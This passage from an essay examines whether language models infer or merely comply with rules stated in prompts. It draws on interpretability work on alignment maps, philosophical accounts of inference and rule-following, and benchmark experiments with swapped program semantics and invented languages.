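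A simplified version with the dog/cat rule shows how. The map first describes each internal state by two coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input, so the state for 7 becomes (7, 7) and the state for 3 becomes (3, 3). We then let the first coordinate stand for "greater than 5", which is legitimate because the number determines whether the condition holds. Patching from 3 into 7 replaces the first coordinate and gives (3, 7).

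No input ever produces this combination, so the map can assign any unused neuron values to it. The algorithm requires "cat", so the map assigns values that make the rest of the network print "cat". The third condition guarantees that such values exist, and there are enough for every combination because small changes to them don't affect the output. The map can do the same for (8, 2) with "dog", and so on.

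An odder algorithm for the same rule has the internal variable "greater than 8" and prints "dog" if that variable is 1 or if the number is 6, 7 or 8. It also gives the right word for every number. If we patch the variable's value from a run on 3 into a run on 7, the variable stays at 0, but the number is still 7, so the required output is "dog". We only need a different map that sends (3, 7) to neuron values that produce "dog". The same network now implements both algorithms perfectly, although they give opposite answers under the same intervention, because the map supplies the answer in each case.

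Chalmers's clock and dial similarly kept a complete record of the object's history, to which we could attach any program. He tried to prevent this by requiring a separate part of the object for each part of the program. The proof gets around this requirement by putting a complete record of the input into every part.

The theorem is a particular problem for the causal view of rules. If the existence of some map is enough, then any network that meets the other conditions and always complies with the dog/cat rule automatically executes it. The view then can't separate compliance from execution in these networks, although the question was whether compliance shows execution. Putnam drew a similar conclusion about programs with inputs and outputs, and thought it reduced theories of mind based on causal organization to theories based on behaviour alone.

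### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. One experiment used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second.

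Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task in training, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet a flexible, non-linear map reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialized models of all four sizes, none of which could do the task. These untrained models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the proof does not guarantee this result. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before and after that point.

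In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to use known algorithms. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", but a system can compute the two in different steps. When the researchers trained a network to use the first method and allowed only linear maps, patching its second layer gave almost perfect IIA for that method and about 75 percent for the other. With non-linear maps the difference almost disappeared, so IIA could no longer be used to tell which method the network had been trained to use.

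Some attempts failed. One algorithm for the puzzle about pairs of objects copies the first object into its internal variable and does all the comparing afterwards. Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50 percent for this algorithm on new examples, although one of them could fit a set of 1,000 training examples almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

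### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to restrict alignment maps to linear functions, such as rotations. This restriction blocks the proof, because the map that sends (3, 7) to hand-picked neuron values is not linear. Linear maps also distinguished the two logical methods, and on the Pythia models their scores rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task.

Each layer of a network begins by multiplying and adding the values it receives, so later layers can easily use information in linear form. A linear map is therefore more likely than a nonlinear one to find information that the network uses. This is another, independent reason to use only linear maps.

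However, a test limited to linear maps may miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks recorded a symbol's position by the size of a pattern, not its direction, so no linear map separates the positions. A network that stored the result of its comparison this way would fail the test but meet the original causal standard. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

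Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they sometimes link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researchers were looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk, and one let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, combined with harder tests. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also contribute part of the answer.

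*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a limit on how far linear maps may stretch their inputs. It also notes that more than one alignment can connect the same pair of causal models, so restricting the maps doesn't necessarily leave a single alignment.

### Preferring simple maps

We could prefer the simplest map that works instead of banning non-linear maps. The results from Pythia give this some support. The eight-layer map worked on the 410-million-parameter model throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. Training seems to have made the relevant information easier to extract. So the complexity of the map a network needs might be more informative than whether a perfect map exists.

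It is hard to know how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Suppose a linear map reaches 94 percent for the dog/cat rule and a four-layer map reaches 100 percent. The network may have stored the condition in a slightly non-linear form, or the larger map may have supplied the missing 6 points itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's states. Those researchers proposed several ways to measure or control a probe's complexity but never agreed on a standard.

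The causal view also wasn't quite about simplicity. A network might test the condition reliably but store the result in an inconvenient code. On this reply, it would count less clearly as executing the rule than a network with a convenient code, even if both always responded to the condition in the same way.

### Requiring the map to work on new cases

A map that has only stored answers should fail on cases it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in training. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained model. The trained model still reached 100 percent with a non-linear map and did reasonably well with a linear one. This is the best evidence so far that restricting how a map is evaluated, without restricting its form, can separate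 a network that does the task from one that doesn't.

It also shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of new cases. Testing on new names exposed the map, but testing on new sentences didn't. For the dog/cat rule, a tester might hold out some numbers, all numbers above 100, or all numbers written as words, and could get a different verdict each time. A network that really compares single digits but can't read longer numbers would fail the test on numbers above 100. A test can also fail because of the map rather than the network. The researchers couldn't align one of five separately trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm, even though that copy had learned the task. They suspected that they had trained the map badly.

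Geiger and colleagues make generalization central to their answer, but they don't use it to redefine implementation. They accept that, with no limits on the map, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. Such a map would, in principle, let us control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains the network's behaviour.

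Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another system for the puzzle about pairs. One of its parts checks whether the first pair matches. Another calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing checks the second pair separately, but we can still define a variable for it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts agree. With this definition, the system implements the obvious algorithm. But to make it behave as if the first pair had changed, we would have to fix one part's output and rewire the other part so that it used only the second pair. Many people would say this system doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes a good explanation.

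A good explanation should let us predict what the system will do in new cases, and perhaps after further training. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and smiling or frowning faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, because she only has to recognize whether the arrows match and the rest of her procedure stays the same. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would do on variations of a task, such as judging whether a price falls in a given range when the currency changes.

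This answer keeps the definition simple, but it gives up the claim that the right causal structure, in the minimal sense, is enough. To say that a network executes the dog/cat rule in an interesting sense, we also need to know how it applies the same procedure to new inputs. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate limits on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks, so there may be no single standard. Defenders of the causal view can reply that how a network handles new inputs is itself a fact about its causes and effects, but they would then have to say which new inputs matter.

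A rule stated in a prompt suggests some of them. Researchers could train the map on the original dog/cat rule, freeze it, and then change the threshold to 8 or swap the two words. The map in the proof chooses an output for every combination separately, so once frozen, it would give the right word under a new rule only by luck. The definition of a semantic encoding required the map to stay fixed across rules for much the same reason. But a network might test every condition correctly and store the result in different places for different prompts, and a frozen map would then miss a comparison the network had made.

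## The view that inference needs understanding or norms

Some philosophers think that no description of a mechanism could show that a system infers, even if the description also holds for new prompts. A chain of causes can lead from "the number is 7" to "dog" without anyone concluding anything, just as the smell of smoke can make someone think of a childhood holiday. These philosophers hold that to infer, one must also grasp that the conclusion follows, or take part in a practice in which people ask one another for reasons. The argument usually begins with a short dialogue from 1895.

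### Achilles and the Tortoise

In the dialogue, by Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise dictates two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and he challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the missing statement too. The Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes it down as C.

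Achilles now says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this relies on another statement, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", which he hasn't yet accepted. Achilles writes it down as D. The step from A, B, C and D to Z then needs a statement E, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

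The Tortoise accepts everything Achilles writes down but never infers the conclusion, Z. Accepting a conditional is different from using it, and adding more conditionals to the list doesn't help. In an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to the puzzle in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took its moral to be that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

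A prompt, like Achilles's notebook, can contain premises such as the dog/cat rule and "the number is 7", but modus ponens can't be just another line in it. A user could add "if the rule holds and the number is greater than 5, write dog", and then "now apply the previous line", but this only gives the model more text to continue. At some point, the network has to produce a word from the text without a further written instruction. Extra lines may still improve the output, but only because training has given the network some way of responding to them.

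This makes two simple tests of inference unreliable. A model that repeats the rule and agrees that "dog" follows has done no more than the Tortoise did. But a critic can't demand that modus ponens be written down somewhere inside the network, because a person who had to consult a written law of logic before every step could never infer anything. The regress doesn't show what inference needs instead, since a lookup table also gets from text to word without a further premise.

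### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) considers someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. According to Boghossian's **taking condition**, this person infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

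The condition separates inference from association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought reliably follows the first and depends on its content. But the man doesn't treat his having fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering, so it would make no sense to criticize him for making a bad argument.

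Carroll's regress threatens this account in two places. First, the thinker has to arrive at the view that his premises support his conclusion. If he infers this from a general principle, he must also take that principle to support it, which requires another inference. Second, he has to get from "these premises support this conclusion" to the conclusion itself, a step the Tortoise does not take in Carroll's dialogue.

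Boghossian's answer to the first problem is that the most basic takings come from intuition. It simply strikes the thinker that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For the second, he describes a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention controls his strokes, though he doesn't infer anything from it during the rally.

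The tennis player's intention has the same form as the dog/cat rule. If that intention can control what he does without his making an inference, then executing a conditional may be different from making an inference, and a model might do the first without the second. Boghossian would add that the player is an agent whose intention controls him rationally, and Boghossian doesn't think this is true of a machine.

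Many philosophers reject the taking condition even for people. Wright (2012) thinks the regress is a reason to drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference, and Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, also rejects it as a test for theories of inference. Quick inferences like the one about the streets are the hardest case for the condition, since people don't notice any taking when they make them. Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit.

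An experiment could show that a model meets part of the condition. Researchers could look for an internal state that depends on whether a prompt's premises support a conclusion, then switch that state without changing the premises. If the model stopped drawing the conclusion, and the state worked the same way for many different conclusions, then something that functions like taking would help cause the model's answers.

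Boghossian requires more than that. He thinks inference must be something a thinker does and controls, so that we can hold the thinker responsible for doing it badly, whereas we don't blame people when their digestion goes badly. He therefore excludes machines, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we may hold responsible the people who design, build or use them. He excludes animals and the human visual system for similar reasons. He says he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him, and allows that a simpler one may cover what we are tempted to call inference in machines.

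No experiment on a model could show that it meets this further requirement. Two people could agree about everything the model will print and every cause inside it, but disagree about whether it is responsible. Their dispute would be about the meaning of "inference" or about who should answer for mistakes. Who should answer for mistakes matters when a shop's model approves a fraudulent order and someone has to bear the loss, but deciding that doesn't help predict which orders the model will approve.

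### Inference without taking

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue from psychology rather than responsibility that people make many inferences without being aware of them. In one experiment they describe, participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. They then saw p for a twentieth of a second, between masking images that kept them from consciously noticing it. This made q easier to process. Showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned both. A simple association between p and q should work in both directions, whereas modus ponens leads only from p to q.

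They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- Both states have parts arranged in a definite structure, as sentences do and pictures don't.
- A rule built into the system leads from the first state to the second because of their structure.
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

A rule is built into a system if, barring faults, the system moves to a state that fits the "then" part of the rule whenever it is in a state that fits the "if" part. The system doesn't have to represent or endorse the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite Carroll because a system that had to represent every rule it used would never draw an inference.

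The rule must also be a logical one, which applies whatever the subject is. A system with a fixed routine that takes it from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows a rule about rain, but on this account it doesn't infer. It would infer if it represented the statement "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and reached the conclusion by a built-in rule of modus ponens.

The same distinction applies to the dog/cat rule. A network trained to print "dog" after large numbers would resemble the routine about rain. A network that combined the rule in its prompt with the fact that 7 is greater than 5, and would do the same with any other condition and word, could be making a bare inferential transition. An in-context rule is a good test because the prompt supplies the conditional premise, so only the logical step has to be built in.

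Experiments can provide a lot of evidence about this requirement. Researchers can change the condition and the words while keeping the form of the rule, and use activation patching to test whether the network stores these parts separately and combines them in the same way each time. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found no variable binding (the ability to keep a slot such as "x" separate from whatever fills it) in transformers, and a 2024 study that found only a limited ability to combine parts systematically. Both studies predate today's models, so their results may no longer hold, but similar experiments on current models could settle that.

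The phrase "barring faults" is harder to test. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a system can have a rule built in and still break it most of the time because something keeps interfering, and that a system can reliably obey a rule it doesn't have. To keep interference from excusing every error, they count an error as a fault only if it comes from a different system or from a lower level, such as damage to the brain. Researchers have no agreed way to divide a transformer into such systems and levels. So when a model does worse on Wason's puzzle with letters and numbers than with nurses and gloves, one researcher could say that something interfered with its logic, and another that it never had a general rule.

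### Association or inference?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a more practical way to tell inference from association. They say that evidence can change an inference, but only conditioning can change an association. If you learn that bananas are really red and that someone has been tricking you, you stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But if a certain fish once made you vomit, its smell may still make you feel sick even after you learn that the fish was poisoned.

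Psychologists know two main ways to break an association. In extinction, one thing repeatedly appears without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. In counterconditioning, the old association acquires an opposite value, for instance through punishment.

Gottlieb and colleagues use this test to ask what kind of thinking language models would do if they thought at all. They are replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that models don't think because a thinker must be mostly rational and models would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made none. They then go through the ways in which people change what a model does:

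| Method | Example | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always writes "furiously" after "sleep" reads many texts where other words follow | extinction |
| Training on people's ratings | Raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" | counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting for how randomly the program picks words | Answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | not aimed at any particular step in thought |
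| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | neither kind of conditioning, but not rational persuasion either |

The dog/cat rule belongs in the last row. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like association, especially if it involves rules. But they argue that a reason can change a thinker's mind only if she comes to believe it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so on this view nothing a user writes there could become a belief or rationally persuade the model. They conclude that if models think, they probably only associate.

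The argument that a model can't form new beliefs because its weights are fixed is doubtful. A woman with severe amnesia might be unable to store anything new for more than a few minutes. If someone hands her a card with the dog/cat rule and shows her a 7, she can read the card, see that 7 is greater than 5 and say "dog". If the card had the two words swapped, she would say "cat". We would surely say that she inferred the answer, although she will soon forget the rule. A model's internal activity also changes with the prompt while its weights stay the same. Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgments and lasting beliefs as thoughts. They say that acting for a reason probably takes at least belief, but they don't explain why a passing judgment couldn't be enough.

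Their first classification is also open to question. Thousands of texts in which other words follow "sleep" would weaken the link to "furiously", but they would also be good evidence that "furiously" rarely follows "sleep". Similarly, someone who had seen a thousand red bananas would rightly stop expecting yellow ones.

Researchers could swap the two words in a prompt once and check whether the output changes immediately. An immediate change would rule out extinction, which takes many exposures. Gottlieb and colleagues could accept this result and still deny that the model had responded to a reason. The remaining disagreement would be about whether a state that lasts for one conversation can be a belief, and resolving it wouldn't change anyone's predictions of the model's output.

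### Plus and quus

All these accounts assume that there is a fact about which rule a thinker follows. The sceptic in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein denies this. In the example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out, you have only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic claims that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

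$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have done so far fits both rules. The sceptic doesn't question your memory or your arithmetic, and he admits his suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

The sceptic argues that your disposition to answer 125 if asked doesn't establish that you meant plus. Your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime. He can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers you could ever add and gives 5 for all others. Your dispositions then fit both rules again. We can't settle the matter by appealing to what you would answer with a much larger brain and a much longer life, since nobody knows what such a person would do.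 If we add that this person would carry out your intention to add, we assume the fact that the sceptic asked for.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a girl regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. We would say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly following some other rule. More generally, her dispositions are facts about what she will say, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she *ought* to say.

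The argument about finite dispositions applies to a language model, which can read only a limited number of tokens. A model might print "dog" for every number above 5 that fits into its context. Its behaviour would fit both the dog/cat rule and a rule that requires "cat" for all numbers too long for it to read. Looking inside the network doesn't automatically show which rule it follows, because we would still have to decide, as with the network that went wrong only at 5, which of its features belong to the rule and which are faults or limits.

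Kripke's argument doesn't distinguish models from people, whose brains are also finite and who also make systematic mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument would work against anything that is supposed to have content, whether or not it is a mind. A critic therefore can't use it to show that people really follow rules and models only seem to. If some fact about people answers the sceptic, we have to ask whether it is also true of models. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set the sceptic aside, because psychologists need an account of unconscious inference even if it leaves some uncertainty about which rules people have.

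Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for such a fact. We are entitled to say that someone means plus by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. When a customer hands over a slip that reads "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five red apples, each is entitled to say that the other means five by "five". Someone who had lived alone on an island since birth would have no one to agree with, and whatever seemed right to him would be right.

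On this answer, we could say that a model follows the dog/cat rule if it agrees with us in enough cases, which is easy to test. But this requires little more than compliance, and a large lookup table could do it too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn also objects that a community is as finite as a single person, so its agreed answers also fit more than one rule, and whatever seems right to the community will be right. Someone might therefore want more than agreement, and ask whether a model belongs to the community, so that others can correct it and ask it for reasons.

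### Commitments and sanctions

The philosopher Robert Brandom builds on Sellars's work to develop this idea into a theory of meaning. Sellars had placed pattern-governed behaviour between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. For Brandom, inferring is a move in a social practice. If I say that an apple is green, I commit myself to other claims, such as that it isn't red. Other people keep track of what I am committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping, and they may challenge me if I contradict myself.

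The theory gives a central place to what Sellars called material inferences, which are good because of what they are about. One example is "this is an apple, so it is a fruit". Sellars thought this argument was fine as it stood, though many logicians would say it leaves out the premise "all apples are fruit". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, by contrast, count the step from "red" to "coloured" as an inference only if the thinker also represents that red things are coloured.

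Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models. The models learn inferences such as the one from "apple" to "fruit" from how people use words, not from programmed laws of logic. Arai and Tsugawa also think training on people's ratings gives the models norms. A low rating works as a sanction, and the correct output is the one the feedback supports.

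The dog/cat rule is not a typical material inference, because nothing about the number 7 itself makes "dog" the right answer. A follower of Brandom could say that the user makes the inference good for that conversation, as friends might agree on a house rule for a card game. To take part in the practice, the model would have to accept the inference because the prompt licenses it, and stop accepting it when the prompt changes.

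The argument from ratings is less convincing. Gottlieb and colleagues classify the same kind of training as counterconditioning, which they illustrate with a shock collar that teaches a dog to stay in the yard. The two papers agree on how the training works, so its details alone don't determine whether it gives a model a norm or a habit. Brandom himself insists on distinguishing what people do from what they ought to do. If careless raters regularly rewarded "cat" after a 7, the ratings account seems to imply that "cat" would be correct, although the prompt still required "dog". Blackburn makes the same objection about a community rather than raters.

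Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether models use concepts in reasoning, which Brandom distinguishes from merely sensing things. Another difficulty they acknowledge is that his theory is about whole statements, while a network works with continuous numbers.

Some of what Brandom requires can be tested. A tester could have a model accept the dog/cat rule and the fact that the number is 7, then insist that the right output is "cat". A model that kept track of its commitments would object and cite the rule. If it had printed "cat" by mistake, it would withdraw the answer once the tester pointed to the rule. The tester should also try bad objections, because a model that gives in to every complaint isn't responding to reasons. Models could differ widely on such a test, and the results would help a developer predict how a model will behave when users argue with it.

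However, no result would show that the model is committed to anything. In Brandom's theory, commitment is a status within a practice in which people keep score on one another, so it depends partly on whether people are prepared to treat the model as a participant. A shop can ask an employee why she broke the refund rule and dismiss her if she has no good answer. If a model breaks the rule, the shop can rewrite the prompt or complain to the model's supplier. People who disagree about whether this difference matters may also disagree about whether the model inferred anything, but they have no reason to expect different answers from it.

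## Does behaviour follow the rule when rule and habit disagree?

As with the odd/even shortcut, a tester can tell whether a model uses the stated rule or a familiar pattern only from prompts where the two lead to different words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model using the rule gives the required word a probability of 0.97 and the other word 0.02, while a model following habit gives the familiar word 0.97 and the unfamiliar one 0.02. When rule and habit both favour "dog", both models output it with a probability of 0.97. When the rule requires "cat" and habit favours "dog", the model using the rule is about 48 times as likely to output "cat". If two independent prompts of this kind both produce the word the rule requires, the ratio rises to about 2,350.

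Strange wording alone may also cause mistakes, as it may have in the disguised Blocks World problems. A careful experiment therefore includes rules that are strange but don't conflict with any habit, such as rules with made-up output words. Wason's cards and the RULEBREAKERS problems set logical form against content, whereas the experiments below mostly set a written rule against something the model learned in training.

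### The learning-to-reason paradox

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on simple logic problems about a person called Alice. Each problem gives facts and rules, and the model must say whether they prove a further statement. For example, if Alice is happy and the rules are "if happy, kind" and "if kind and tall, proud", the model can prove that she is kind but not that she is proud, because nothing proves that she is tall. Any statement without a proof counts as false, as in logic programming. The researchers picked the adjectives at random, so their ordinary meanings did not help the model.

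Forward chaining, a procedure from logic programming, solves all these problems by adding the conclusions that the rules support until there are none left to add. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT is large enough to carry it out. They set the parameters by hand so that the first layer parses the problem and each later layer carries out one round of the procedure. This network solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

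They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on 560,000 examples, which they generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The answers-first method starts by choosing which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks random facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem of this type, and the correct procedure is the same for both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps a problem needs, where guessing would score 50%.

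| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both kinds didn't solve the problem. The model again did almost perfectly on new problems from the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2 percent after a small change to the answers-first method.

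Zhang and colleagues blame statistical features, their term for measurable properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7 percent of problems with 80. A model could do quite well on long problems by using their length alone. Unlike the odd/even shortcut, which existed only because the tester had chosen 2, 4, 7 and 9, this one follows from logic, so it will appear in almost any collection of problems unless someone deliberately removes it.

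For problems with up to 80 rules, the researchers removed the link between the number of rules and the answer by discarding examples until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules. On this balanced set, the accuracy of the model trained on the original rules-first problems fell from 95.5 to 88.3 percent at six steps, so it had evidently been using the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 percent on six-step answers-first problems, up from 57.3 percent for the original model.

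Removing many such features at once is much harder. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8 percent have the answer "true". If we also fix the number of rules at 58 and keep the average number of conditions per rule within a narrow range, 99.1 percent do. Only 0.9 percent are then "false", so to make half the answers "false" without shrinking the set, a researcher would have to generate about 56 times as many problems (0.5/0.009).

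Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the evidence is stronger for the answers-first model than for the rules-first model. On problems from the other method, the answers-first model did worse at two steps than at six, which is hard to explain if it applied rules one after another and made occasional mistakes. The rules-first model, however, stayed above 99 percent on unfamiliar problems of up to two steps and scored 96.0 percent at three. It may have learned a procedure that works for short chains and relied on statistical features for longer ones.

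BERT learned this task from labelled examples, and nothing else would have made it sensitive to the number of rules. Current models have learned from far more text and usually get a rule in the prompt, without any special training on it. The habits that could mislead them mostly concern the usual meanings of familiar words and symbols.

### Programs whose symbols change meaning

Programming languages are useful for testing whether a model follows a rule over such a habit, because their rules are exact and researchers can change them. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They gave eleven models programs in a simplified version of C, together with a complete set of rules for running them, and asked for the final value of every variable.

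In one condition, they left the programs alone and changed the rules so that common symbols exchanged meanings. The plus sign now meant subtraction, the minus sign meant addition, and "<" meant "greater than". Consider this program:

`n = 1; while (n < 5) { n = (n + 1); }`

Under the usual rules, the program counts up and ends with n at 5. Under the swapped rules, the loop runs only while n is greater than 5. Because n starts at 1, the loop never runs and n stays at 1. A model that ignores the swap will answer 5.

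In another condition, the researchers replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in modern text, and defined each letter in the rules. The correct answer is again 5, and a model has no habits with these letters to help or hinder it.

The rules came in two notations. Small-step semantics breaks a computation into very small steps, while K semantics uses fewer, larger ones. Before the main test, the researchers checked whether the models could match rules in each notation with English descriptions. Most models did this almost perfectly, so trouble reading the notation explains few of the later errors.

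The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 human-written programs, with small-step semantics before the slash and K semantics after it.

| Model | No rules in prompt | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 25 / 29 | 5 / 4 | 12 / 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to reason step by step | 75 | 77 / 75 | 2 / 3 | 48 / 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 / 93 | 3 / 21 | 77 / 72 |
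| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 / 98 | 7 / 71 | 86 / 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 / 100 | 63 / 41 | 95 / 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 / 99 | 79 / 79 | 99 / 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 94 |

GPT-5-mini solved every program without seeing any rules, so its perfect score with the usual rules doesn't show that it read them. Swapping the symbols' meanings is a much more informative test. Most models did far worse with swapped meanings than with new symbols, although both conditions require a model to look up what each symbol means, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. Asking Llama to reason step by step tripled its score on the usual meanings but didn't help with the swapped ones.

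The swap hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. A model that always went by the usual meanings could not have scored 98 percent, so at least one language model from 2025 can follow a written rule against a very strong habit. But on computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it got 69 percent right with the usual meanings and only 39 or 26 percent with the swapped ones, depending on the notation.

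The scores for new symbols are also encouraging, but weaker evidence. In a short program, a model could guess that an unknown letter between "n" and "1" near the end of a loop means "plus", because loops usually count upwards. It would get the right answer out of habit, without using the rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested whether models could name the rules that apply to a piece of a program, without keeping track of changing variables. With small-step semantics, GPT-5-mini did this about equally well for usual and swapped meanings (80 and 81 percent), although the swap lowered its score on final values by 21 points. At least in that notation, it probably chose suitable rules but applied them incorrectly. In the hardest test, models had to write down every step of a program's run, with the rule used and the value of each variable. Seven of the eleven models never managed this, and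 the best score was 35 percent.

### Rules for invented languages

Tests that use programs examine a model's habits about a few dozen symbols. Zimmerman and colleagues tested broader habits about how text looks, using invented languages whose rules conflict with those habits. For each rule, they collected 50 answers per model from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and a Qwen model with and without its thinking mode. The prompts described the languages but contained no examples of correct output.

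One experiment tested whether models repeat letter pairs merely because they appear in the prompt. Two prompts listed the same pairs, all rare in English. One asked for a story in a new language built from them, and the other asked for a story in ordinary English. If models simply repeated the pairs, both stories would contain many of them. For GPT-4o, the typical share of rare pairs was 57 percent in the new language and 0.2 percent in English. OLMo and Qwen also showed a clear difference. The Llama base model used hardly any rare pairs in either case.

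In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and give it the ending "-qw". A stricter version of the prompt required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Nearby verbs in English are usually related in meaning, so following this instruction means departing from the pattern of ordinary text. All five models used less similar verbs under the stricter instruction, though they varied in how reliably they added the ending.

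The translation tasks come closest to conditional rules. In one of them, one language marks past, present and future tense with "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz", while the other uses "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw" for the same tenses in the same order. A model that copies an ending gets the tense wrong. It has to identify the tense and then find the other language's ending for it, while also meeting about a dozen other requirements.

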